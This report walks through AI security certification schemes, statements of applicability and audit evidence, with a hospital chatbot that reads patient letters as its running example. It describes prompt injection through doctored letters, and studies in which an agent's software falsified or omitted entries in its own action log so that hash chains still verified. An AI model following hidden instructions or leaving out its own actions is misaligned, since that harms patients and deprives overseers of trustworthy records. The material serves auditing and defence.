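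HITRUST selects AI requirements more by the type of technology than by the possible harm. One of its own examples of rule-based AI, a calculator for prescription doses, gets 27 requirements, while the chatbot that finds letters gets 44. The chatbot gets more because its type of model can be attacked in more ways. For example, a hidden instruction in a letter could take over the chatbot but not the calculator. But someone who altered the calculator's rules could poison patients, which is surely worse than most of what could go wrong with a letter search. The hospital can therefore learn very little from the number of AI requirements about the harm a successful attack could do.

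These counts are from version 11.4.0 of HITRUST's framework, and the contents of a tier change over time. According to Bright Defense's *HITRUST CSF v11.8.0 Adds AI And Compliance Mappings*, version 11.8.0 affects organisations that begin an e1 or i1 after 7 May 2026. Because frontier models now help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities faster, HITRUST has also asked for comments on proposed changes to five e1 requirements and fifteen that apply to the i1 and r2. A supplier should take its final count from the assessment software, and a hospital comparing two e1 certificates should check which version each one used.

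### Levels, marks and optional requirements

OWASP uses levels in much the same way, but lets the developer choose the level. Its AI Security Verification Standard gives every requirement a level from 1 to 3, and a system must also meet the requirements of any levels below its own. Level 1 covers the basic defences that any AI system should have. Level 3 covers difficult or specialised defences, for systems where a failure would be serious enough to justify the effort. A chatbot that reads patient letters would presumably need at least Level 2. OWASP doesn't certify anyone, so a supplier that advertises Level 2 may have done all the checking itself.

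Singapore comes closest to setting tiers by organisation size. Its Cyber Security Agency runs two national marks. Cyber Essentials is for small and medium-sized firms that are starting out, and covers basics such as knowing what equipment the firm has, updating software and keeping backups. Cyber Trust is for larger firms and those that depend more on digital systems. It has five tiers, and the number of subjects an organisation must address rises from 10 in the lowest to 22 in the highest. In April 2025, the agency extended both marks to AI, cloud services and the computers that control industrial machinery.

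Even in Singapore, risk matters as well as size, because an organisation applying for Cyber Trust assesses its own risks to help find the right tier. But a chatbot supplier with ten employees would naturally look at Cyber Essentials first, even if it held many patients' letters.

AIUC-1 has a single certificate, but some of its requirements are mandatory and others optional. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, counts 51 requirements in six domains, with 49 of the requirements still active after an update in early 2026. All seven requirements in the data and privacy domain are mandatory, as the newsletter Resilient Cyber also notes, while the security domain has both mandatory and optional ones.

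Two agents with the same AIUC-1 certificate can therefore have different safeguards. The optional ones may also differ a lot in importance, because software can enforce some requirements while others are purely about having the right documents and processes, as Aguardic points out. A hospital should ask the supplier for a list of the optional requirements it took on, since the certificate alone doesn't show them.

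Under AIUC-1, the choice of which systems to assess depends more on risk than on size. The certificate covers particular agents, and *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) explains that a company with several usually starts with those that make the most decisions on their own, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. By that rule, the chatbot would come before an assistant that books the supplier's meeting rooms.

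In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2 reports, announced a new joint certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. A supplier that presents this certification to a hospital should be able to explain how it relates to AIUC-1.

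### Who checked: the levels of STAR for AI

STAR for AI keeps the same catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, at every level, and the levels differ in who examines the supplier's answers.

Level 1 is a self-assessment in which the supplier publishes a questionnaire about how the service implements the matrix. In a stronger version, called Valid-AI-ted, the supplier also submits the questionnaire to an automated check and receives a badge if the questionnaire passes.

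Level 2 requires an independent assessment, and a supplier needs a validated questionnaire on the registry before it can start. It then has a choice of routes, which the Cloud Security Alliance designed mainly around the certificates that companies already have:

- Through ISO/IEC 27001, a supplier extends its ordinary security certificate to AI by adding the matrix. It doesn't need an AI management system certificate.
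- Through ISO/IEC 42001, it starts from the AI management system and adds the matrix's controls.
- Through SOC 2, it has the AI controls assessed as part of an accountants' report, which its customers may already know how to read.

The Alliance also offers what it calls "the broadest assurance package", which apparently combines the two ISO routes. It is for highly regulated industries and companies that want to stand out as much as possible.

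A chatbot supplier that already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would probably find that route the quickest. All the routes lead to a Level 2 badge, and none is a higher tier than the others, but they give the hospital different assurances. For example, a supplier can take the ISO/IEC 27001 route without anyone having certified how it manages AI across its organisation.

The meaning of Level 2 has also changed since the Alliance introduced it in November 2025. At first, according to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, a completed questionnaire and a score from the automated tool. An outside auditor therefore examined the management system, but the company itself answered the questions about the matrix, and only software graded the answers. The company could also answer "yes" for a control with minor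 gaps if it documented the gaps and gave a date for fixing them.

The Alliance called this an initial version, and it now describes the matrix's controls on the ISO/IEC 42001 route as both implemented and assessed. That is a considerable improvement, but the level's name stayed the same, so a hospital looking at an early Level 2 listing should ask whether anyone outside the supplier has examined the individual controls.

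The AIUC-1 trustmark can appear on a listing at either level, because the Cloud Security Alliance didn't limit it to companies at Level 2. A listing could therefore carry the trustmark for an agent that AIUC tests with attacks every quarter, alongside a questionnaire that nobody has audited.

Neither the levels nor the supplier's role shortens the catalogue. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), which apply to the chatbot supplier, cover every control in all 18 domains, so the role changes the instructions more than the number of controls. HITRUST's selection instead removes some requirements and leaves the wording of the rest unchanged.

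### Levels defined by the attacker

RAND's levels come from the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's permission. RAND defined each level by the kind of attacker that the defences should be able to stop from stealing the weights.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
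|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable such agencies on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

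This kind of level is, in principle, more useful to a buyer because it addresses what the buyer wants to know. It is also much harder to certify. An assessor can count controls or confirm that an outsider checked them, but has to judge whether they would stop a hundred skilled people for a year. A test can show that a system falls short of Level 4, but it can hardly show that a system reaches Level 5, because no testing firm has a billion dollars to spend on the attempt.

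*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn one of these levels into controls, and it covers the highest, Security Level 5. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft, was published in March on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. No certificate for the standard exists. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

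Like NIST's AI overlays, the draft builds on SP 800-53 and lists only what an organisation must add or change. It goes beyond ordinary practice, as two of its controls show.

One is an air gap, which means the network on which the company develops, trains and internally uses its most capable models would have no connection to any outside network. The network could span several buildings, but only over encrypted links. Each link would need two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic.

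The other is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the "weight enclaves", the isolated parts of that network where the models run. This works because weights are very large and most of what a model produces is small. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the connection out of the enclave can carry one million bits a second. A page of text would get through in a fraction of a second, but a thief who had taken over every computer inside would need the whole connection for 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to send the weights out.

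Ordinary baselines don't require such measures because they don't assume so capable an attacker. Against most criminals, a company can rely on promptly updated software. Thiergart and colleagues assume an opponent whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, so any piece of software might have a hole that only the attacker knows about. The limit on the connection is meant to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail". Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on controls like this, which take years to arrange, because a company can't add a shielded building or a new security feature in its AI chips a few weeks before it needs them.

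The controls are also a heavy burden. Any transfer too big for the connection would have to travel on encrypted disks, and the authors concede that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. They also don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data. The second problem resembles the doctored letter, and they list it as an open question even at the highest level of security. For now, they would isolate outside data until both software and a person have checked it.

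The draft isn't yet set up for certification in the sense used here, which would need an approver from outside the company. It adapts its rules for approving buildings from those American intelligence agencies use for their secure rooms, but it makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the approving authority.

The chatbot supplier has little use for Security Level 5. It rents its model, so it has no weights to protect, and Level 5 would put the model on a network with no outside connections, where hospitals couldn't reach it. The level is intended for a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own, and which earns more from that research than from selling access. The supplier might reasonably ask the company it rents from which of RAND's levels it has reached, but even a high level would give a hospital very little evidence about whether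 the chatbot leaks letters.

### Are tiers a good idea?

The best argument for tiers is that they let a small firm start with fewer requirements. The chatbot supplier may have ten employees and nobody who works on security full-time. If the only HITRUST certificate available covered 226 requirements, the supplier might well give up and send its customers a questionnaire instead. A certificate covering 88 is a realistic target, and an outsider checks at least those. The supplier can move up a tier once it has the staff and income.

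Although HITRUST offers a range of assessments, it argues that small organisations, such as rural health systems, need the same cybersecurity as large ones. It suggests that they rely on their suppliers' assessed controls, and says that health companies may be able to rely on a certified cloud provider for as much as 85% of an assessment's requirements. If that holds for the chatbot supplier, the i1's 226 requirements are less daunting than they sound, and the case for stopping at the e1 is weaker.

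Tiers have two serious drawbacks. Buyers tend to see the badge and miss the level, and suppliers have little reason to correct them. "HITRUST certified" is a true description of a company with an e1 and of one with an r2. Even a buyer who notices the level may not know what it stands for, because the schemes use similar names for different things:

| Scheme | What changes from one step or selection to another | What the buyer should ask |
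|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | The number of controls; with the r2, the checking too | Which general assessment? Is the AI part included and passed? |
| OWASP's verification standard | The number and difficulty of controls | Who verified it? |
| Singapore's marks | The number of subjects, mostly by size and digital maturity | Which mark and which tier? Does it cover the AI system? |
| AIUC-1 | Only the optional controls | Which optional controls did the supplier include? |
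| STAR for AI | The checking | Which level, by which route, and since when? |
| RAND's security levels | The assumed attacker | Who decided that the level had been reached? |

Basing tiers on headcount understandably lightens the requirements for firms with less money, but the other drawback is that a small firm may run a dangerous system. If the ten-person supplier serves forty hospitals, it could hold more patient letters than any one of them, and a leak would be just as bad for the patients as one from a company with ten thousand staff.

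Setting the tier by the system and its data therefore makes more sense. HITRUST does this when it asks about sensitive data, since the answer doesn't depend on the firm's size. But the answer has little effect, as using patient letters only takes a generative system from 41 AI requirements to 44. The choice between 88 and 226 requirements in total matters far more, and HITRUST lets any organisation that performs an e1, i1 or r2 add the AI part, so in practice the customer has to insist on the higher tier.

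A hospital could avoid shutting out small suppliers by accepting an e1 with the AI part for a trial on invented letters, then requiring the i1 before the chatbot processes real ones.

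## Setting the scope and writing the statement of applicability

With HITRUST, software selects the chatbot supplier's requirements, but a supplier that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to choose its own controls and justify the choice in a statement of applicability. This document records whether each control applies, why or why not, and whether it is in place. A hospital will usually learn more from this document than from the certificate.

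### From a risk to a row

The supplier starts with the scope. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection — Information Security Management Systems — Requirements* (2023), an Indian edition identical to ISO/IEC 27001, requires the supplier to set the boundaries of its management system in writing and to consider where its activities depend on those of other organisations. For the chatbot, one such dependency is the connection that carries patient letters to the rented language model.

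Next comes the risk assessment, under clause 6.1.2. The supplier decides how much risk it will accept, lists what could happen to the information in scope and names an owner for each risk. It then estimates how likely and how serious each risk is. Suppose it rates a letter with hidden instructions as fairly likely and very serious, well above what it will accept. Clause 6.1.3 sets out what it has to do about that:

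1. Choose a way of treating the risk, such as reducing it, avoiding it, passing it to somebody else or accepting it.
2. Determine every control that the treatment needs. The supplier can take controls from any source or design its own.
3. Compare these controls with Annex A, a list at the back of the standard, to make sure it hasn't overlooked a necessary one.
4. Write the statement of applicability.
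5. Write a plan for carrying out the treatment.
6. Have the owners of the risks approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes how StackAware, a company that uses OpenAI's service, treated its risks under ISO/IEC 42001. StackAware passed some of its copyright risk to OpenAI by relying on OpenAI's promise to indemnify customers. To reduce the risk of leaks, it told staff to opt out of letting providers train models on their inputs where possible. It also accepted a small risk that depended on OpenAI's conduct. It applied every control in the standard's Annex A, although it didn't have to.

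Annex A is a list for suppliers to check their controls against, and neither standard makes it a minimum. In ISO/IEC 27001 it has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. The standard describes them only as "possible" controls. The supplier can leave out any that its risks don't require, and must add others if the list isn't sufficient. SecAware's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022), a commentary on a security blog, concludes that an organisation can't adopt a generic set of controls simply because somebody recommended it. The process in clauses 4 to 10, which includes all the steps above, is compulsory for anyone who claims to conform.

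An ISO/IEC 27001 statement must give the reason for including each necessary control and state whether the supplier has implemented it. A valid statement can therefore list a necessary control as "not implemented". The statement must also give the reason for excluding any Annex A control.

The reasons can be uninformative. SecAware quotes a 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 27005, the companion guidance on risk, which let an organisation justify all its controls by stating that the risk assessment had found them necessary. A hospital couldn't tell from such a statement which control deals with doctored letters. In *The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001*, Australia's employment department (DEWR) instead recommends describing how the organisation implements each control, or linking the control to a document that does.

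The two also differ on which controls belong in the statement. The draft allowed only controls that come from the risk assessment, while DEWR accepts controls that an organisation needs to comply with a law or contract, or even for marketing. DEWR's approach seems better for buyers. If a hospital's contract required the supplier to keep logs for ten years, that requirement would appear in the statement, which guides the auditor's work.

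A few companies publish their statements. *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023), from the Dutch software company Visma Verzuim, gives a version number, date and scope in a 15-page document. It also has a table of controls, with columns for whether each one applies, the justification and the status.

### How much of ISO/IEC 42001 is about security

The supplier follows nearly the same steps under ISO/IEC 42001, as set out in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), another identical edition. The risk assessment is broader, because the supplier must also consider consequences for individuals and societies. The supplier can exclude a control because the risk assessment didn't find it necessary or because no outside rule requires it.

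The statement of applicability may lack a column showing whether the supplier has implemented each control. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 calls for the necessary controls and the reasons for including or excluding them, but not for their implementation status. Another clause requires the supplier to implement the necessary controls, so the auditor should check, but a hospital reading the statement may not be able to tell which controls are working.

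The larger problem is that few of the 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 would help against an attacker. None contains the word "security", and most concern documentation, effects on people, data quality, and information for users. By a generous count, six would help: those on event logs, monitoring, testing, the origin of data, telling users about incidents, and suppliers. Even these mostly require the supplier to define or document something. The control on the origin of data, for example, requires it to define and document a process for recording where the data came from.

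Annex B, which gives guidance on carrying out the controls, does list data poisoning, model theft and model inversion as threats that an organisation should identify. The list is explicitly incomplete, but it omits prompt injection, the threat that matters most to the hospital chatbot. The supplier also doesn't have to say in its statement which parts of the guidance it followed.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not seem intended to provide security by itself, since its Annex D suggests adding ISO/IEC 27001 for organisations that want to manage security just as thoroughly. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can resist attack. A particular certificate may be stronger evidence, because a supplier that has identified doctored letters as a risk must add the controls it needs, even if they are not in Annex A. The hospital would have to read the supplier's statement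 of applicability to see whether it includes such controls.

### Eight rows for the hospital chatbot

Neither standard's Annex A has a control designed for doctored letters, so a careful supplier would also check an AI catalogue. The table shows part of the statement it might write, using controls from HITRUST's *AI Security Assessment and Certification Specification*. A complete statement would also cover the Annex A controls.

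| Control | Does it apply? | The supplier's reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs before the model processes them (07.10bAISecSystem.1) | Yes | A letter or question could contain hidden instructions | Partly implemented: the filter checks staff questions but not yet letters |
| Give the model access only to the data and functions it needs (11.01cAISecSystem.5) | Yes | The chatbot could disclose another patient's letters | Implemented: it can search only the letters of the patient whose record is open |
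| Keep an inventory of AI systems, with model names and versions (07.07aAISecOrganizational.3) | Yes | Staff could overlook a change of model | Implemented |
| Restrict who can access and modify the model (11.01cAISecSystem.7) | Yes | Somebody could tamper with the model | Implemented by the model provider and inherited |
| Limit the number and rate of queries (07.10mAISecOrganizational.5) | Yes | An attacker could try thousands of wordings | Implemented |
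| Check monthly for suspicious changes to data, models, code and settings (12.09abAISecSystem.5) | Yes | An insider could rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions | Not implemented; planned for next quarter |
| Publish model cards (06.10hAISecSystem.4) | No | "We rent our model and do not produce any" | None |
| Check data for malicious entries and remove them (07.10bAISecSystem.2) | No | "We do not train models" | None |

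The supplier could have left out the last two rows without comment, because ISO/IEC 27001 requires reasons only for excluding Annex A controls. Including them is better for the hospital, since an auditor can challenge a bad reason more easily than a missing row.

The exclusion in the seventh row is sound because HITRUST requires model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training and limits, only from organisations that build models. The auditor still has to check that the supplier doesn't build any. The inventory in the third row should list only the rented model, and the auditor can ask the engineers whether they have ever fine-tuned it. If they had, the supplier would arguably have produced its own model, and the exclusion would no longer hold.

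The supplier's reason in the eighth row, "We do not train models", is also true, so an auditor could easily accept it without reading the whole control. HITRUST applies the control to data used for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and the supplier's reason covers only the first two. The chatbot retrieves patient letters, and a tampered letter would reach the model that way.

The statement also contradicts itself. In the first row, the supplier accepts that letters could contain hidden instructions and admits that its filter doesn't check them yet. Because the eighth control is also excluded, nothing checks the letters.

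The supplier might have had a good reason for the same exclusion. SecAware cites ISO/IEC 27007, the guidance for auditing these management systems, under which an organisation can exclude an Annex A control that it has replaced with its own variation. By the same logic, the supplier could justify the exclusion if its input filter examined every letter. The auditor would then ask to see the filter process a letter. DEWR says the auditor walks around the organisation, checking whether it has implemented the controls as it described.

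A supplier that had never thought of doctored letters would be harder to catch. Its risk assessment would omit them, its statement of applicability would be consistent with that assessment, and comparing the statement with Annex A wouldn't expose the gap. An auditor who knows how people attack language models would probably notice, but another might not.

### What the supplier can inherit

In the fourth row, the supplier inherits a control from its model provider. HITRUST's summary lists 21 of its 44 AI requirements as partly inheritable and 4 as fully inheritable, which leaves 19 that the supplier must meet entirely by itself. The summary doesn't match the pages on individual requirements, at least seven of which have the answer "Yes, fully", so the supplier should look up each requirement rather than rely on the totals.

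Restricting access to the model is fully inheritable, because the model's parameters are on the provider's computers and the supplier can't restrict access to them.

When a requirement is partly inheritable, such as logging, each company is responsible for its own part of the system. For example, even if the provider filters the text that reaches its model, the supplier still has to show an assessor the filter in its own software.

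The rest stay with the supplier for various reasons. Only the supplier can decide which letters the model may search. Each company needs an inventory of its own AI systems, so neither can use the other's. The two companies have to agree on security requirements, normally in a contract.

A model provider may cover only part of a control that HITRUST labels "fully inheritable". One example is the control in the eighth row, on checking data for malicious entries. The provider can check its own training data, but it can't have checked a hospital's letters before the chatbot retrieved them. HITRUST notes that, depending on how the system is built, the label may apply only to the elements that are the provider's sole responsibility. A supplier that missed this qualification and inherited the whole control would leave the letters unchecked, as it did with the bad exclusion.

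To pass on its results, the provider must take part in HITRUST's inheritance programme and have the AI requirements in an assessment that others can inherit from. A general HITRUST certificate without the AI part isn't enough. If the provider doesn't qualify, the supplier has nothing to inherit, and its options aren't very good:

- It can ask the provider for evidence to show its own assessor, but a firm with ten employees has little influence over a large AI company.
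- With an e1 or i1, it can leave the provider's part out of the assessment. The hospital then has no assurance about that part.
- It can accept a poor result on those requirements, because HITRUST allows some deficiencies, and hope to pass overall.
- It can switch to a provider that does qualify.

The ISO standards have no comparable system for passing on results. The supplier remains responsible and has to manage its provider. Five controls in ISO/IEC 27001's Annex A cover this, including one on agreeing security requirements with each provider and another on monitoring changes to its services. ISO/IEC 42001 adds a control on dividing responsibilities between the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. A certificate held by the model provider helps to show that the supplier chose sensibly. But "our provider handles that" is rarely a good enough reason to exclude a control, because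 the supplier still has to show how it checks the provider's work.

The hospital is responsible for some of the work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to record how they use and configure an AI service, and which responsibilities are theirs and which are the provider's. If a nurse leaves, for example, somebody has to close her chatbot account, and the supplier won't know she has gone unless the hospital tells it.

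### How a scope can mislead

This work applies only within the scope, which the supplier sets. Even an honest supplier can set a scope that gives a buyer the wrong idea.

Certificates often cover something other than the product for sale. In ISO/IEC 42001, "organization" refers only to the part of a larger entity that is within the scope, so a company can be described as certified when the certificate covers only one department. The standard is also open to organisations that only use AI, so a supplier could in principle obtain a certificate that covers how its staff use AI tools but not the chatbot it sells.

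Broad scope wording also causes problems. Visma Verzuim's scope covers customer information in the development, hosting, maintenance and support of its "Software as a Service products", among other activities, but doesn't name the products. That may be fine while a company's products are all alike, but if the company later launched a chatbot, customers couldn't tell from the wording whether the auditor had examined it.

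With AI, the buyer also needs to know which version of the model the assessor examined. One developer may offer several models, and an attack that fails on one may work on another. HITRUST requires the supplier to record the model's name and version in its inventory, but the hospital won't normally see the inventory. The recorded version can also become outdated when the provider updates the model.

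Tools and data flows are probably the easiest to miss. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools, data flows and setting count as part of it. Zeltser warns that a certificate for "the agent" without these details usually won't cover what the customer uses. The chatbot supplier might obtain an accurate certificate for a version that only answers questions, then sell the hospital one that also books appointments. An accurate certificate might also leave out a separate company that stores the searchable copy of the letters.

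The statement of applicability would clear up much of this, but the supplier might show it only to the auditor. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the supplier to write the statement but not to publish it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the supplier must make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives it wide discretion to refuse.

Suppliers have a legitimate reason to be cautious about sharing a detailed statement, because it could help an attacker. HITRUST itself requires organisations with confidential models to limit what they release about a system's architecture, tools and security checks. But a supplier can address this risk by sharing the statement under a confidentiality agreement, and a hospital about to hand over its patients' letters can reasonably insist on that.

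The Cloud Security Alliance's registry offers a partial substitute. In its early Level 2 listings, a hospital can read the company's own, unaudited answers on the AI controls that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The Alliance's chief executive announced these listings in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, 2025).

### Questions to ask about any certificate

The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certificate and look for gaps that matter for their own use. For the hospital, that means asking the supplier:

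1. Which company, sites and products does the scope name, and is the chatbot we are buying one of them?
2. Which model did the assessor examine, by name and version, and is it the one we will get?
3. Which tools can the chatbot use, which companies will store or process our letters, and were they all in scope?
4. Can we see the statement of applicability that the auditor used, with its date and version number?
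5. Which controls did you exclude, and for what reasons?
6. Which controls apply but aren't fully implemented, and when will they be?
7. Which control deals with instructions hidden in a letter, and does it check the letters themselves or only what our staff type?
8. Which controls do you inherit from the model provider, from which assessment, and when does that assessment expire?
9. What do you expect us to do ourselves?

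## Types of evidence and what each can prove

In its statement of applicability, the chatbot supplier claims that certain controls are in place, and an assessor has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose the supplier has closed the gap in its input filter and now claims that the filter checks every patient letter before it reaches the language model. The supplier could support this claim with a written policy, an engineer's account, a screenshot, a log or a signed statement, but some of these would look the same if the filter had never run.

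*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends settling four things before anyone opens a record: the policy and its version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records needed to decide it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our chatbot is safe" specifies none of these. "The filter checked every letter that the chatbot retrieved in March" could meet the requirements, and its wording shows that the assessor needs records of both the letters retrieved and the letters checked.

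### Policies and interviews

A policy is evidence of what the supplier has decided to do. For example, it might require every retrieved letter to go through the filter and include a procedure for staff to follow when the filter blocks one. This shows the assessor that somebody has thought about letters and that somebody is responsible. It doesn't show that anyone follows the policy, which the supplier may have written the week before the assessor arrived. Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) therefore look at a policy's version history and at minutes or tickets from past reviews. A record of the procedure in use, such as a ticket about a letter that the filter blocked in February, would be stronger evidence.

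HITRUST has its assessors look for "a written or undocumented policy", and they can find an undocumented one only by asking people or watching them work.

The Cloud Security Alliance's logging controls start with interviews, before any inspection of records. This order makes sense because an engineer can reveal things that no document mentions. She might explain that letters reach a chatbot both from a scanner and by e-mail, but only the scanned ones go through a filter. She might also describe the system as it was before last month's update, or repeat an answer that her manager rehearsed with her. The auditor can reduce this risk by interviewing two people separately and asking one of them to demonstrate what she described.

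Interviews are probably most useful for finding out which records to ask for. They can show on their own whether a control works if it depends on what people know. For example, if the weekend on-call engineer does not know what to do when the chatbot discloses the wrong patient's letter, the incident procedure has been written but not implemented.

### Settings and screenshots

A configuration export is a file listing a system's settings, and a screenshot is a picture of some of them. For the chatbot, an export might include the model's name and version, the letters it may search, the tools it may use and whether the filter is on for letters. The export is good evidence of what the system could do when the export was made.

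A system's settings are evidence of what it was allowed to do, but not of what it did. Zhao's main example is a fictional firm whose AI agent summarises documents and e-mails them. The agent's settings let it e-mail any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. An assessor can tell from the settings alone that the agent had too much freedom, but not whether it sent anything improper.

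A screenshot can also be edited, come from a test system, or show a filter that somebody switched on that morning. Even a genuine setting may have no effect, for example because a newer part of the software fetches letters by another route. The assessor can address most of these problems by choosing the system, watching an administrator produce the export, and sending through a harmless letter that the filter should catch. To cover the whole of March, the assessor also needs a history of changes to the settings.

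### What a useful log contains

A log can show what the system did, if it has the right entries. HITRUST's six required items cover the model's inputs and outputs but not its calls to tools. The Cloud Security Alliance goes further in some respects. Its auditors check that the log covers inputs that reach the model indirectly (for the chatbot, the letters) and outputs that a filter or a person rejected or changed. They also look for identifiers that link a user's question to the resulting model request and response.

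For an agent that takes actions, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields per action. If the chatbot could book appointments, each entry would contain:

- the action the model proposed, with the exact patient, clinic and time
- the automatic checks that the software ran on the proposal, their versions and their verdicts
- who approved the booking, when, and what text that person saw
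- the command that the booking software actually ran
- what changed as a result, including any error
- the documents the model had retrieved, each with a digital fingerprint
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- which other agent requested the action, if any

The proposal and the command need separate fields because software can change a request between the two. The field for retrieved documents matters most for doctored letters, because without it an investigator may learn that the chatbot disclosed another patient's details but not which letter made it do so. The list doesn't explicitly include the language model's version, which is on HITRUST's list, so the supplier should add it. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers' contracts may prohibit logging it.

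Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the automatic check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, including the correct one, while a search by field returned only the correct one.

### Exposing altered entries

An audit trail is a record from which an investigator can reconstruct who did what and when. Unlike an ordinary log, which an administrator can edit, it is protected against alteration, usually by a hash chain.

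A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the one before. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, in this way:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, the number *n*, contents of entry *n*)

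Suppose an administrator removes a patient's name from entry 500. The entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the break. To hide the change, the administrator would have to recalculate every entry from 500 onwards, but this takes a computer very little time and leaves the chain consistent. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the chain with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. The supplier could send the latest fingerprint, 64 characters long, to the hospital every night. The hospital would learn nothing about the contents from it, but could later use it to check whether anyone had altered the entries up to that point.

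Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten places. A hash chain alone exposed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 caught those changes too. But only a fingerprint published outside the system exposed a forked log, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent versions and shows them to different people.

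They published their fingerprints on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. That is cheap, but a hospital and its supplier hardly need a blockchain, because they can easily agree on someone to hold the fingerprints.

Write-once storage prevents changes and deletions for a set period. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look for write-once or append-only logs "where feasible". The auditor should also find out who controls the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if the same operator runs both the system and the append-only log, customers still have to trust that operator.

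### Events that never reached the log

All these protections begin when the software writes an entry. If it never writes one, the chain has no gap to find.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with coding agents. They modified one agent's software so that it falsified its own record as it ran, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28. Records can also omit events without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects any reply containing several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of its records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

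Careful reading doesn't help much in detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and gave them to readers along with the originals. The best language model noticed 49% of the alterations, and groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37%.

Zhao proves that no cleverer way of reading the log would solve the problem. For example, the agent might send three e-mails in March, all with approval, or it might also send a fourth without approval and leave it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that relies on the log alone must reach the same verdict in both. If that verdict is "every e-mail had approval", it is wrong in the second case. An honest assessor can therefore only answer that the log doesn't settle the matter.

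The remedy is a second record, written by something the agent's software doesn't control. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between the agent's software and the model, and compared the two records in both directions. In their strictest test, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

The chatbot supplier sends every request to another company's model, so that company's bills could serve as a second record. If the company billed for 10,412 requests in March and the supplier's log contains 10,380, someone has to explain the other 32, which may be harmless retries. To check the claim about the filter, the assessor could compare the filter's log with the log from the database that stores the letters, preferably with a different administrator for each log.

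The Cloud Security Alliance's auditors check that logs are complete by sampling users' interactions. As with the threat register, a sample of entries can't reveal what is missing, so auditors need to start with an interaction and check that it was logged. For example, they could have a nurse ask the chatbot a question at 10:42 and then look for it in the log.

### Logs as a second copy of the letters

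Because HITRUST requires exact inputs and outputs, the log will contain text from patients' letters, and more engineers may have access to the log than to the letters. The Cloud Security Alliance wants input logs to leave out sensitive personal details unless the feature needs them and the supplier protects them properly. A supplier that follows both catalogues has to keep the details and protect the log as carefully as the original letters.

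A supplier's policy may prohibit outsiders, including assessors, from reading logs that belong partly to customers. When the Alliance's auditors check whether sensitive data has been kept out of such logs, they may cite the policy and skip the inspection, or look at logs from a test system instead. This protects patients, but the auditors may never see a real log entry.

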